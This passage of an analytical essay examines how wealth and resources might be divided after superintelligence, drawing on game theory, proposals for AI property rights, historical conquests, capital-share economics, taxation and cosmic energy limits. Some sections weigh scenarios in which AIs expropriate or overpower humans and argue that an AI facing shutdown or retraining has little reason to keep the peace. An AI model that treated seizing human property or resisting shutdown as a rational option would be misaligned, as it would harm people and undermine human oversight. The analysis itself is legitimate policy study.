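Maynard Smith's basic game assumes that the animals are equally strong. If the newcomer instead wins with probability *p*, attacking a holder who fights back is worth 40*p* − 100(1 − *p*) on average, while walking away is worth 0. Attacking is better than walking away once *p* is above 100/140, or about 71%. A newcomer with a 60% chance of winning would average −16 by attacking, so it should still leave the holder alone, and possession can survive a modest difference in strength.

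A newcomer with a 99% chance of winning would average 38.6 and should attack. A holder who resisted would average −98.6, so it would do better to hand over the territory. The two sides still avoid a fight, but now the stronger one gets everything. This is roughly Lermen's view of the Aztecs and the Spanish.

A frail pensioner's house is safe from stronger neighbours because other people would come to the pensioner's aid. Humans would similarly need a superintelligence to have something to lose by robbing them, even if they could not fight back. Robbing them might end trade that the AI values, or upset other AIs on which it depends.

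### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from a prisoner's dilemma, which is even bleaker than Hawk–Dove because a side that expects an attack does better to fight than to yield. Humans and AIs each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. If both ignore, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both get more if neither attacks than if both do. Salib and Goldstein also mention the game of chicken, which has the same structure as Hawk–Dove, as a possible model, but they prefer the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

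Current law makes the outlook bleak. Companies own their AI systems, so they can shut down or retrain one whose aims differ from theirs, with the state's help if necessary. Such an AI has little to gain from keeping the peace. Promising not to shut it down would not help much, because humans could break the promise. If AIs were growing stronger every year, humans would have a reason to attack while they could still win. A treaty in which each side agreed not to destroy the other would be worthless, because no court would be left to punish the winner.

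Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, all of which corporations already have. An AI might invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time that it could use as it liked. Each bargain would be small enough for a court to enforce, and both sides would gain from it. If trade were worth an extra 300 points a year to each side, peace would be worth 5,100 to each after seven years, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. In this simple version, though, a side that expected the other to attack would still do better to attack as well. *Consider granting AIs freedom* makes a similar case, arguing that rights would give AIs less reason to deceive and manipulate people.

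This reason for peace disappears once humans have nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein think that day may be further off than most people expect. Even an AI that was better than humans at everything might hire them for routine tasks, because its time would be too valuable. But somebody could also build a cheap, simple AI to do the routine work. Salib and Goldstein concentrate on AIs of moderate power. They concede that a system able to overpower humanity reliably might need nothing from us. So humans and AIs may stop depending on each other, and lose this reason for peace, long before anyone reaches another galaxy.

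### Would robbing humans frighten other AIs?

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, makes an argument that would apply even if humans had nothing to sell. He works for Mechanize, a company that supplies training environments to AI labs. He asks why the other 49 American states do not seize all the property in Alaska, which is worth about $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution, and they would easily win a war. Affection for Alaskans is part of the reason, but he thinks the main one is that people elsewhere would fear losing their property too. People who expect to lose their property stop working and investing, so the states that seized Alaska's would soon find less to buy. AIs that owned property under the same laws as humans would have the same reason to leave human property alone, even if its owners lived entirely on rents and dividends.

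Assadi's main evidence is War Communism, the Bolsheviks' attempt between 1918 and 1921 to nationalise industry, requisition crops and end private trade. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview, he says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was fighting a civil war at the time, so expropriation cannot account for the whole collapse. The Bolsheviks also needed the work of the people they robbed, whereas humans in Assadi's future produce nothing, so robbing them would reduce output only if it alarmed other AIs.

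Daniel Filan, the interviewer, doubted that robbing humans would alarm AIs, because AIs could choose to rob only those who do no useful work. Assadi replied that each generation of AI will eventually become obsolete, so any AI that helped to set this precedent would later be among those who could be robbed. Filan asked about the very best AIs, which might never become obsolete. Assadi thought that weaker AIs might respond with something like a general strike, or at least demand higher wages. But Filan pointed out that the best AIs could seize the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves on them, which no human conqueror has been able to do.

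Assadi's argument is much stronger for small human holdings than for the enormous ones in the shareholding claim. Suppose humans hold 1% of all wealth and AIs hold the rest. If robbing humans caused enough distrust to shrink the economy by 1%, AIs as a group would gain nothing. If humans held 60%, the economy would have to shrink by 60% to cancel the AIs' gain. Assadi expects AIs to own most property eventually, because they will earn more than humans and invest what they earn.

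An AI might also profit from a theft that hurt AIs in general, because it would keep everything it stole and bear only part of the damage. Filan imagined that each AI had a 0.5% chance of starting to expropriate people, after which the others would have less reason to hold back. With 200 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one starts is about 63%. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but thought that AIs might police one another.

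A clearly marked group can sometimes be robbed without unsettling everyone else. In 1290 Edward I expelled the Jews from England and took their houses and the debts owed to them, and Christian landowners went on buying and selling land. *Dos Capital* predicts that AIs would do something similar to humans if humans did not lose their wealth fast enough by other means, and says that this has often happened to groups with a lot of wealth and little power. Assadi answers that the natural dividing line need not be between humans and AIs. If AIs develop gradually and work alongside people in mixed organisations, a conflict might set one mixed group against another. He thinks that denying AIs all rights would make a division between humans and AIs much more likely.

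Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI rapidly surpasses everyone else, since that AI would not need anybody's trust. He considers this unlikely because an AI improving its own software would have to use existing chips and generate its own data. The argument would also fail if many AIs could coordinate so well that they acted as one. He doubts this as well, since even perfectly rational parties can have trouble revealing what they know and binding themselves to keep a promise.

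### What happened to conquered owners

Assadi also disputes the lesson that Lermen drew from the Spanish conquest. The conquerors took a great deal, but not everything. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and the city of Tlaxcala kept some of its land. Some Indian royal houses held their estates throughout British rule and lost them only after independence. In a story he tells on AXRP, the Mongols planned to kill the population of conquered China and turn the country into pasture, until an adviser named Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead.

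In all these cases the conquered were useful to the conquerors. Taxing the Chinese made sense because they were productive, and the Spanish found Mexico easier to run with the help of its old rulers. People living on dividends in an economy of AIs would be neither productive nor useful for governing. Assadi regards Tasmania as the clearest case in which total expropriation may have served the conquerors' interests. Europeans arrived there around 1800 with far better technology, shared no legal system with the inhabitants and found no government to negotiate with. They killed many of the Tasmanians and removed the survivors to a penal colony, where most died. Assadi thinks that AIs and humans could avoid a similar encounter if they lived under the same property law from the start, before the gap between them grew that large.

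Assadi gives American policy towards the Cherokees as an example of expropriation that was foolish even on selfish grounds. Thomas Jefferson wanted the Cherokees to take up modern farming so that they would need perhaps a tenth of their land and could give up the rest. Andrew Jackson later broke the agreements and removed the Cherokees altogether, which gave other tribes good reason not to trust the United States. But Jefferson's plan, which Assadi considers economically rational though not necessarily just, was itself a half-forced sale of most of what the Cherokees owned. If a far stronger AI treated human shareholders this way, they might live comfortably on what remained, but their original holdings would no longer determine who got what.

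The arguments that property would survive are fairly convincing when owners are similar in strength or need one another, but much weaker for an owner who is useless to the others and defenceless. The institution of property could well survive superintelligence, with AIs or a few powerful people respecting one another's claims, while most of today's titles became worthless.

### If the old titles lapse

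Suppose nobody can enforce the old property titles, but humans have avoided catastrophe because at least one superintelligence is aligned in some way. Who gets what then depends on what that AI is trying to do.

An ethically aligned AI would divide resources according to its own view of what is good, which its developers would have influenced through training. Lermen thought that people who had sped up AI development might end up with nothing. An AI with an ordinary human sense of fairness might well give everyone a generous share, but moral theories disagree about how to divide resources. An egalitarian AI might divide everything equally. A utilitarian AI, which would try to maximize total happiness, might give most resources to digital minds that could produce more happiness than humans from the same energy. An AI that agreed with the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that people are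 entitled to whatever they acquired justly, might restore many of the old property titles. An ordinary person could do very well or rather badly depending on which theory the AI applied, and would have no vote on the choice.

If the AI obeys one person, that person decides who gets what, and everyone else lives on gifts. The gifts could be enormous and still be a small share of the giver's wealth. Someone with four billion galaxies of a hundred billion stars each could give away 1% of them and provide each of eight billion people with 500 million stars. *Dos Capital* similarly says that charity would take only a small share of total wealth, and that it would be all people without capital could hope for once they had lost their bargaining power. But the giver could attach conditions, take the gifts back, or leave out anyone he disliked, and nobody could stop him.

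A small group in control would also have to divide things among its own members. If five members each held a fifth, three could vote to rob the other two and raise their shares to a third each. Each of the three would then have to worry about the next vote. Because the members are roughly equal in power, they have good reason to agree to leave each other's holdings alone, as in the Bourgeois strategy. People outside the group would have no such protection. Mowshowitz expects most groups like this to redistribute something but keep control and accept almost total inequality.

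Outsiders might still prefer a group to a single ruler. If any one person has a 20% chance of being generous, a group of five has about a 67% chance of including at least one generous member. Even that member's share, a fifth of the reachable universe, would be plenty to give away, provided that they could use it without the others' permission.

The remaining possibility is an AI that follows a public specification. If the specification requires the AI to obey national law, the legislature decides who gets what, and an ordinary citizen keeps whatever property and benefits the law provides. Today's shareholdings are most likely to survive in this case, but they are still not safe, because the legislature could tax them. In a democracy, most voters would own very few AI shares and might vote for such a tax.

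Much would depend on whose law the AI obeyed and who could amend its specification. A farmer in Nigeria can't vote in American elections, so a specification that followed only American law would leave him dependent on American goodwill. If a company's board could rewrite the specification without anyone else's consent, a small group would rule even though the specification was public, and an ordinary person could lose everything at the next revision.

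### Is choosing what an AI obeys a choice about division?

In most of these cases, choosing what the AI is aligned to also means choosing who will divide the resources. An AI company that trains its system to obey the chief executive gives him that power, even if nobody there has considered who should get other galaxies. Developers might choose obedience only because it proves easier than ethical alignment or is ready first. Commercial interests also favor obedience, since rich customers and owners would probably prefer an AI that does what they ask to one that might decide they have too much.

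The choice may leave the division open. For example, a specification could require the AI to carry out whatever settlement a later assembly of humanity agreed on. But somebody would have to write down who could sit in the assembly, how it would vote and who would control resources until it finished. If the specification left those things out, the people who already held resources would be in a strong position to keep them.

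Someone who wants a fair division therefore has a reason to care how AI companies write and amend their specifications now, even if superintelligence would make today's tax law irrelevant. Whether a superintelligence would follow those specifications depends on whether alignment works, but without some form of alignment, humans probably wouldn't get to divide resources at all. What an ordinary person receives could depend more on who has the authority to change an AI's instructions than on how much stock that person bought beforehand.

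## What would full automation do to shares of wealth?

Even if courts, or whatever replaces them, still protect property after superintelligence, some fortunes can grow faster than others. Shares of wealth then depend on how much of the economy's income goes to owners of capital, who those owners are, and how much they reinvest.

### Hammers and hands

A carpenter with one hammer gets some use from a second and hardly any from a third. As hammers become more plentiful, each one earns less for its owner, and workers' labor becomes worth more. *Capital in the 22nd Century* argues that this has kept inequality from compounding, because when the rich accumulate capital, they lower the return on it and raise wages. Trammell and Patel compare the rich to people who own all the oases in a desert and keep digging new ones until the desert is a swamp. The owners have far more water to sell, but the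 price has fallen so much that their total income is lower.

Economists describe this with a production function, a formula for how much an economy makes from given amounts of capital and labour. A common one is

*Y* = [*aK*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour, and *a* is the weight on capital. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms swap workers for machines. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 20% more machines per worker, σ is about 2. If firms pay for each input at the value its last unit adds, capital income divided by total wages equals *a*/(1 − *a*) times (*K*/*L*)^ρ. Accumulating capital lowers the capital share when σ is below 1, because ρ is then negative, and raises it when σ is above 1.

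The table starts from a capital share of 40% and shows what happens to it as capital per worker grows and nothing else changes.

| Capital per worker | Capital share if σ = 0.5 | Capital share if σ = 1 | Capital share if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 times | 25% | 40% | 49% |
| 10 times | 6% | 40% | 68% |
| 100 times | 0.7% | 40% | 87% |

Workers get richer even in the last column, where capital has grown a hundredfold. Wages there are 4.6 times their starting level, although they make up only 13% of income. The Cato Institute (2026), arguing against a tax on computing power, also says that wages can rise while capital's share rises faster.

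The actual capital share has not collapsed as it does in the first column, because inventions have let each worker use more and more capital. Most evidence still puts σ below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Among countries with the most advanced technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have lower capital shares. Piketty thought σ was above 1, partly because the capital share in Britain and France dipped in the mid-twentieth century, when capital was scarce. Trammell and Patel think heavy regulation and recovery from the wars could explain the dip. They add that if machines had already been good replacements for workers, each new invention should have permanently sped up growth, but growth in the richest countries has been roughly steady.

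### When machines build machines

Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that machines are plentiful and can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it. Robots could then mine the ore, build the factories and run them, so an extra robot would be useful even without an extra worker. As capital grows without limit, labour's contribution becomes negligible and capital's share of income approaches one. Output is then close to *AK*, where *K* is the amount of capital and *A* is how much each unit of it produces in a year. If *A* is 0.3, owners reinvest 80% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, the economy grows at 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.05, or 19% a year.

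In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could make substitution easy and raise the capital share. But he argues that the share would reach 100% only if machines could replace workers perfectly in everything, so that σ is infinite, or if capital grew forever. Even an infinite σ would not be enough by itself. A worker who can do the same job as a machine can still earn what the machine would cost, so wages become a negligible share of income only when there are vastly more machines than workers. Whether that happens depends on whether people would ever stop building machines.

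People stop adding machines when a new one no longer earns enough to cover its own wear and reward savers for waiting. In the σ = 2 column, if capital is at first worth three years of output, an extra dollar of it earns about 13 cents a year. If 5% of capital wears out each year and savers want another 3%, nobody adds to the stock once the return falls to 8%. In this example, that happens when capital per worker reaches nine times its starting level. The capital share then stays at two-thirds, and workers permanently keep a third of all income. But if AI made every machine twice as productive, the return would never fall below 10.7%, so people would keep adding capital and its share would approach 100%.

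Albrecht thinks fast progress greatly raises the return savers need, because this year's chips lose value when next year's are better. At 30% depreciation, the figure Trammell and Patel themselves give for the graphics chips used in AI, savers would need a return of about 33%. Machines in the example would have to become more than six times as productive to earn that return at every level of capital. This probably overstates the obstacle. An outdated chip still does as many calculations as it did when new, and it has lost value only because a dollar now buys a better one. As long as progress continues, a dollar of new machinery will also produce more and more, so obsolescence alone is unlikely to stop accumulation forever, though a shortage of land or energy could.

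### Would people still pay for people?

The formula treats everything an economy makes as one product. But people may want some things specifically from other people, and no number of robots can supply those. Ben Thompson made this case in January 2026 in *AI and the Human Condition*, published in Stratechery, his newsletter on the technology business. The share of Americans working in agriculture fell from 81% in 1810 to about 1% two centuries later, and most of the others had jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined, such as Thompson's own as a podcaster. Thompson expects people to keep preferring human art, company and lovers, and to pay for them.

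Five months later, Patel interviewed Trammell together with Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind. Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector and thinks it could be much larger than ballet and live music. A doctor's job includes insurance forms and phone calls that AI could take over, but patients might still pay more for a person to deliver the diagnosis. In one of Imas's experiments, people bid real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, they bid much more if a person had made it than if an AI had. When they learned there would be 500 copies, bids for the human-made print fell a lot, while bids for the AI-made print did not change. Imas takes this as a sign that buyers were paying for a connection with the artist.

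If machines make everything else without human help, the labour share equals the share of spending that goes to human work. If people spend $60 of every $100 on one another's services, the labour share is 60%, however many robots there are. Trammell agreed that full automation of other goods could push the overall capital share either way. If people tired of robot-made goods quickly enough, their prices would fall faster than their quantities rose. Computing has followed this pattern so far, as the number of transistors has grown enormously while the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen.

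That is more cautious than his December essay with Patel, in which they expected the capital share to rise to one, but his central forecast had not changed. He imagined a Mongolian centuries ago predicting what people would buy once machines were abundant. Since people can use only so many horses, yurts and pots of yogurt, the Mongolian might expect them to spend nearly all their money on singers. In fact people invented new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Thompson also relies on invention, but of new jobs rather than new goods. The history of new jobs and new goods doesn't settle the matter, because until now making the new goods has also required workers.

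Imas declined to make a forecast. He recalled that David Ricardo, writing during the Industrial Revolution, correctly predicted that machines would take over the jobs of his day but missed that people would spend the savings on new kinds of work.

### What the figures show so far

The capital share in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%. Trammell and Patel report a recent rise to as much as 44% in American business outside farming, though the share for the whole economy is lower and flatter. The rise is also disputed, and Imas mentioned research finding that the labour share has not fallen if the accounting rules are held constant.

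A more useful measure of the capital share for this argument counts wages throughout a product's supply chain. A factory may have hardly any workers and still depend on people who build its machines, mine the metals and drive the lorries. For computers and electronics made in the United States, Trammell puts this share at around 50% and says it has been very stable. If a whole supply chain ran without people, its capital share would reach 100%. Trammell has also discussed with Forethought how to measure whether capital is becoming self-replicating. Such measures could detect full automation in one industry long before it showed up in national income.

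According to Imas, the Budget Lab at Yale has so far found almost no effect of AI on the labour market, even in the most exposed occupations, apart from slightly weaker hiring of junior software developers.

This evidence is a weak test of the prediction. The estimates of σ come from machines that needed people to run them, and may not apply to machines that don't. Trammell and Patel would also expect a flat capital share until the last tasks that need people are automated. Nobody has collected the data that would help most, which would show, across many jobs, how much extra customers would pay to keep a human involved and how their spending would change as automated goods became cheap. Nor can anyone survey demand for products that AI has yet to invent.

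### Do fortunes stay frozen or drift apart?

Even if nearly all income goes to capital, ownership of that capital could be concentrated or widely spread. If everyone earns the same rate of return and saves the same fraction of it, each person's share of wealth stays the same, however fast total wealth grows.

Laine worried about this frozen world. He argues that fortunes change hands today because talent is surprisingly hard to buy. Rich investors often can't recognise it, there is little of it to hire, and many of the best people would rather pursue their own projects. So talented newcomers keep beating rich incumbents. But under full automation, anyone who can pay for the computers can run another copy of the best AI researcher, and the copy won't leave to start a rival firm.

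One reader of L Rudolf L's essay pointed out that the freeze is unlikely to be complete, because some people are more patient than others. Suppose two people start with $100,000 each and earn 20% a year. One saves half of her income and the other saves 90% of his, so their fortunes grow at 10% and 18% a year. After 50 years she has about $12 million and he has about $390 million, roughly 33 times as much. He spends less than she does for the first 22 years, then more, by a widening margin. When wages mattered, heavy saving by the rich would have lowered returns and raised her pay, but under full automation it does neither.

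Even a few such savers could come to own most of the wealth. If everyone starts with equal wealth, and 1% of people save 90% while the rest save 50%, the 1% own a quarter of all wealth after 50 years and 92% after 100. This also weakens the case that human work will last. Patel pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors and dancers, but keeps most of his wealth in Meta, which spends it on data centres. If people like this come to own nearly everything, their tastes will determine what the economy makes, and the share they spend on human services could be tiny. Imas answered that most rich people eventually want admiration, and build libraries to get it. He agreed that if a few people wanted only to accumulate wealth, their preferences could dominate.

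One of Alexander's replies to Laine in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* was that large families divide fortunes. If a tycoon has four children and each of them has four, each child inherits a quarter of the fortune and each grandchild a sixteenth. But a fortune growing at 18% a year is about 143 times as large after 30 years, so each of the four children would inherit about 36 times what the tycoon began with. Alexander doubted that family size would matter much, because some of the rich would choose not to split their wealth.

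He also thought that people could turn a basic income into capital. If everyone received $50,000 a year and investments grew a thousandfold annually, someone who saved half of the first payment would have $25 million a year later. That would rescue people who had entered the new economy with nothing, but it would not help them catch up with a billionaire whose money had grown just as fast. It would also create a new division by age, because anyone who began saving a year later would have a thousandth as much.

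He found taxes the most convincing reply. He expected voters who tolerate billionaires today might be less tolerant of immortal billionaires who did no work. Suppose a government took 2% of all wealth each year and shared it out equally. If people otherwise saved and earned at the same rates, a family with 100 times the average wealth would have 37 times the average after 50 years and 14 times after 100. In the earlier example with the patient 1%, the gap would stop growing at about 260 to 1, provided the tax did not change how much anyone saved.

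Laine doubts that governments will do this. He relies on *The Great Leveler*, a history that attributes every large past reduction in inequality to total war, violent revolution, state collapse or a pandemic. Trammell and Patel are more hopeful, as long as democracy lasts. They argue that governments would no longer need to let people keep large fortunes as a reward for hard work, and that voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

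### Investors, heirs and poorer countries

Wealth is already very unequal. Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everybody's wealth earned the same return and wages vanished, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. But much of what poorer households own is housing, which is not useful to robots. The richest 1% own 54% of the publicly traded shares that American households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. Trammell and Patel suggest that the coefficient for income could reach 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

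Large investors may also earn better returns. They can afford expert advice and can buy into private companies, which often do most of their growing before they go public. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Trammell and Patel expected that trend to continue, because outsiders find it hard to value a firm whose main asset is secret technology. By June, Trammell was less worried. Over 80% of the market was still public, OpenAI and Anthropic seemed likely to list their shares before long, and AI might make disclosure cheaper. He guessed it would become easier for ordinary people to own a share of everything.

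Shares of wealth also depend on how much risk investors take. Over a long enough period, wealth tends to collect with people who come close to maximising its average growth rate, because cautious investors fall behind and reckless ones go bust. This is why Trammell and Patel advise people who start with little to take unusually large risks, while admitting that most of them will lose everything.

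Young people today can save from their wages. Without wages, a child's prospects would depend on how much the parents own, how many children share it and how much the parents pass on. An heir who spent the family fortune could never earn it back, and neither could their descendants. Trammell and Patel therefore expect rich families to make more use of trusts that limit what heirs can spend. *Dos Capital* objects that the very rich would probably stop dying. Each fortune would then stay with the person who had been patient enough to build it, leaving no inheritance to spend or tax.

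Poorer countries face a similar problem. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, largely by importing machines and methods that made their workers more productive. If machines can run without workers, companies have little reason to build factories where workers are plentiful, and countries' incomes per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital they started with. Oil and minerals would help some poor countries, but only around 5% of the world's income comes from natural resources, and foreigners own much of the natural resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

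Imas thought that cheap, openly available AI models might still let countries such as Nigeria skip a stage of development, as Nigeria did when it adopted mobile banking faster than Germany. Trammell advised poorer countries to start buying shares in the world economy now, through a national fund or subsidies for citizens' own investments. Even small savings grow quickly when returns are very high. He would also keep training workers, in case full automation takes decades.

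### Who would pay a capital tax?

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. They concede that it would slow growth, because people reinvest less when the government takes part of the return. They would also tax large inheritances especially heavily. About half of what people leave behind is money they had meant to spend themselves, so taxing inheritances should discourage saving less than taxing capital does.

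Albrecht objects that workers could end up paying the tax through lower wages. Savers who insist on a 3% return after tax will stop building machines until the return before tax is high enough to provide it. In the earlier example, capital grew to nine times its starting level. With a 50% tax on returns after depreciation, savers need 6% before tax, and capital stops at about twice its starting level. Wages end up 35% lower than without the tax, and workers would be 19% worse off even if the government gave them all the revenue. A worldwide tax would not solve this, because savers can avoid it by spending their money instead of investing it.

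The objection is strong during a long transition in which people still earn wages, but weaker once there are no wages left to fall. Someone who owns nothing would rather have a share of the economy, even if it grew more slowly as a result, and *Dos Capital* argues that in such a rich world even a very small tax could support everyone. The calculation also assumes that savers won't accept a return below 3%. In Trammell and Patel's account, the people most likely to own everything would reinvest almost regardless of the return, so taxing them would shrink the capital stock much less.

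The economist Tom Holden proposed taxing consumption instead, because what people consume matters more to their lives than what they own on paper. A flat consumption tax does not penalise waiting. At a 20% return, someone with $100 can spend it now or spend $120 next year. If a consumption tax adds 25% to every price, they can buy $80 worth of goods now or $96 worth next year, still 20% more. A 50% tax on the return would cut the reward for waiting to 10%.

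Trammell and Patel accepted much of this in notes they added in January. When capital does all the work, they wrote, a flat consumption tax would cause no inefficiency if the revenue were paid out equally. But it would not stop ownership from concentrating if large investors earn better returns, and a billionaire who reinvests everything would pay nothing until he spends. The rich might also delay spending until a friendlier government cut the rate. So the choice between the two taxes depends largely on whether the worry is unequal living standards or the power that comes with owning most of the capital.

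Korinek and Lockwood (2026) describe a first stage in which AI displaces workers but humans still consume most of what the economy produces. In a later stage, autonomous AI systems also use a growing share of resources for purposes that never reach a human consumer, so consumption taxes would miss much of the economy. Brookings' *Future tax policy* gives the example of AI-run companies that put most of their surplus into more data centres and power plants, and so report little profit to tax.

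A government could tax data centres, but their owners might build the next ones elsewhere. Robot factories would not need to be near skilled workers, and high returns would let investors shift their capital abroad quickly. If capital earns 5% a year, an investor who sends all new investment abroad needs about a decade to have twice as much there as at home. At 100%, that takes less than a year. Countries can punish a small tax haven today with little harm to their own economies, but a haven that attracted most of the world's robots might soon outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Some owners might also move to international waters or into space, where no government has jurisdiction.

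Owners cannot move land to escape a tax, and taxing land does not reduce the amount of it. But a tax on land and other natural resources cannot raise more than they earn, which is now about 5% of income. Trammell and Patel expect that share to stay low for a long time, then rise towards 100% once solar panels and robot factories have filled the available space.

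## Are resources limited enough for the division to matter?

Trammell and Patel's forecast for natural resources assumes that the economy will eventually reach a limit to its growth. Physics does limit growth, and some of the limits are closer than the size of the universe suggests. If growth could continue forever, there might be no point in arguing over shares, since anyone who wanted more could wait for it.

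### Why most galaxies are out of reach

Gravity holds the Milky Way and 54 other galaxies together as the Local Group. The space between this group and others is stretching at an accelerating rate, which cosmologists attribute to an unknown form of energy called dark energy. According to *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021), the distances between groups will eventually double every 12 billion years.

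The expansion of the universe can be shown on a map where the galaxies stay in place while the scale changes. If distances double every 12 billion years, a ray of light covers about 8.7 billion light years of today's map in the first 12 billion years. The distance it covers on that map halves in each 12 billion years after that, so the total never exceeds about 17 billion light years, however long the light travels. Ord's fuller calculation, which uses the present rate of expansion, gives 16.5 billion.

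The reachable universe is a sphere of that radius. It contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, but less than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can in principle observe today. About three galaxies become unreachable every year, or roughly one part in five billion, so losing 1% takes about 50 million years. After about 150 billion years, nobody will be able to leave the Local Group.

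These figures assume travel at the speed of light. Spacecraft averaging a tenth of that speed would get a tenth as far in every direction, so they could reach only a thousandth of the volume, which contains about 20 million galaxies.

Settlers in nine-tenths of the reachable galaxies could also never send anything back to Earth. Ord estimates that only about 2 billion galaxies are close enough for a traveller to arrive and return a signal before the universe's expansion makes the gap uncrossable. For someone who stayed on Earth, owning a galaxy beyond that range could only mean deciding in advance what the settlers or machines should do with it.

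### How soon would growth reach a limit?

Ord puts humanity's energy use at about 12 trillion watts. The table shows how long it would take to grow from that level to various limits at three growth rates. The middle rate, 19%, comes from the earlier example of an economy run entirely by machines.

| Energy source | Output in watts | Years at 2% growth | Years at 19% growth | Years if use doubles annually |
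|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 490 | 56 | 14 |
| The Sun | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1,570 | 179 | 45 |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | 2,850 | 325 | 81 |
| The reachable universe | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 3,900 | 444 | 111 |

The starting figure hardly matters. Beginning at 20 trillion watts would bring each date in the 2% column forward by only 26 years.

Nobody could keep to the schedule in the last two rows. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across, so collecting its output within 2,850 years would require travelling faster than light. Settlers expanding at light speed for *t* years could reach everything within *t* light years, a volume that grows with the cube of *t*. Its annual growth rate is about 3/*t*, which is 2% after 150 years, 0.3% after 1,000 years and 0.0003% after a million. Resources would grow even more slowly than this, because the Milky Way is a thin disc, the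 gaps between galaxies are typically millions of light years wide, and the accelerating expansion of the universe eventually stops the growth altogether.

An economy growing at 19% a year could be using all of the Sun's energy output within two centuries. A century or two later, its energy supply would be growing more slowly than today's world economy, and large gains for one person would increasingly have to come from other people.

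Living standards could rise even with a fixed supply of energy, because people might keep finding better uses for it. But someone with twice as much energy could use the same inventions to do about twice as much, so anyone with large ambitions would still care how the energy is divided.

### Spend the energy now or save it?

Starlight provides a continuing supply of energy, while matter holds a store that can be used up. Energy never disappears, but it stops being useful once it has spread out as heat at the same temperature as its surroundings. The amount of usable energy left ultimately limits what anyone can do.

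Ord estimates the total energy of the reachable universe at around 10⁷⁰ joules, but 69% is dark energy, which nobody knows how to use. About 98% of the matter is either dark matter or gas spread so thinly between galaxies that collecting it may be impossible. Stars release less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while matter dropped into a black hole could release 5.7% of its mass as energy. At that efficiency, the Sun's mass could sustain its present output for about 800 billion years.

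Growing demand would use up even these savings quickly. If energy use could somehow keep growing at 2% a year, it would exhaust the full 10⁷⁰ joules in about 5,500 years, only about 1,650 years after it passed the combined output of every star in reach.

As one of Lermen's commenters noted, people could instead save their matter for the distant future, which might allow far more computation in total. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy proportional to the temperature (Landauer's principle). Empty space is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and cools as it expands. In 500 billion years it should be about a trillion times colder, so the same energy could in theory support a trillion times as much computation.

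Ord treats this as an upper bound. Hardware may not work at such temperatures, and it would have to run extremely slowly to avoid warming itself. He also notes that the physicist Charles Bennett and colleagues have questioned whether waiting is useful.

Even if waiting works, it is risky, because a war could destroy the stored energy or the owner's successors could decide to use it for something else. The amount of computation that a store of energy could power would roughly double every 12 billion years, so waiting that long is worthwhile on average only if the chance of losing the store in the meantime is below one half. Someone who doubts that any institution can last 12 billion years would use the energy early, as would someone who wants as many friends as possible alive at the same time. Someone who wants the largest possible number of lives over all of history might save nearly all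 of it.

Dividing the resources would let patient and impatient people follow their own plans, provided that those who had spent their share could not take what others had saved. Groups of galaxies will eventually lose contact with each other, after which people in one group can no longer rob people in another. Patient and impatient people might therefore do well to settle in different groups of galaxies.

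### How much is an equal share?

Dividing 20 billion galaxies equally among 8 billion people would give each person two and a half galaxies, with between 125 billion and 12.5 trillion stars. The next table shows each person's equal share of energy if people can use only part of that space. It also shows the share after a thousand years of 1% annual population growth, which would multiply the population by about 21,000. For comparison, the average person now uses about 1,500 watts.

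| What people can use | Share among 8 billion people | Share after 1,000 years of population growth |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 25 million watts | 1,200 watts |
| The Sun | 5 × 10¹⁶ watts | 2.4 × 10¹² watts |
| The Milky Way | 5 × 10²⁷ watts | 2.4 × 10²³ watts |
| The reachable universe | 5 × 10³⁶ watts | 2.4 × 10³² watts |

If people could use only the sunlight that reaches Earth, a thousand years of modest population growth would leave each person with less energy than people have today. If they could use the Sun's entire output, each of the 170 trillion people alive by then would have a fifth as much energy as all of humanity uses now. So there is a good case that supply would far exceed anything most people want, as long as the population grows only by ordinary births.

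Digital minds would change this, because copying one might take minutes. If the number of minds doubled every year, each mind's equal share of the Sun's output would fall to 1,500 watts after 45 years. A digital mind might need much less than that, but halving the energy each one needs would delay the shortage by only a year.

Giving every mind an equal share would also reward people for copying themselves. If one of 8 billion people made 8 billion copies of himself, which takes 33 doublings, he and his copies would together get half of everything, and everyone else's share would be cut in half. Any division meant to last would need a rule for newcomers. One option is to make people provide for their children and copies out of their own share.

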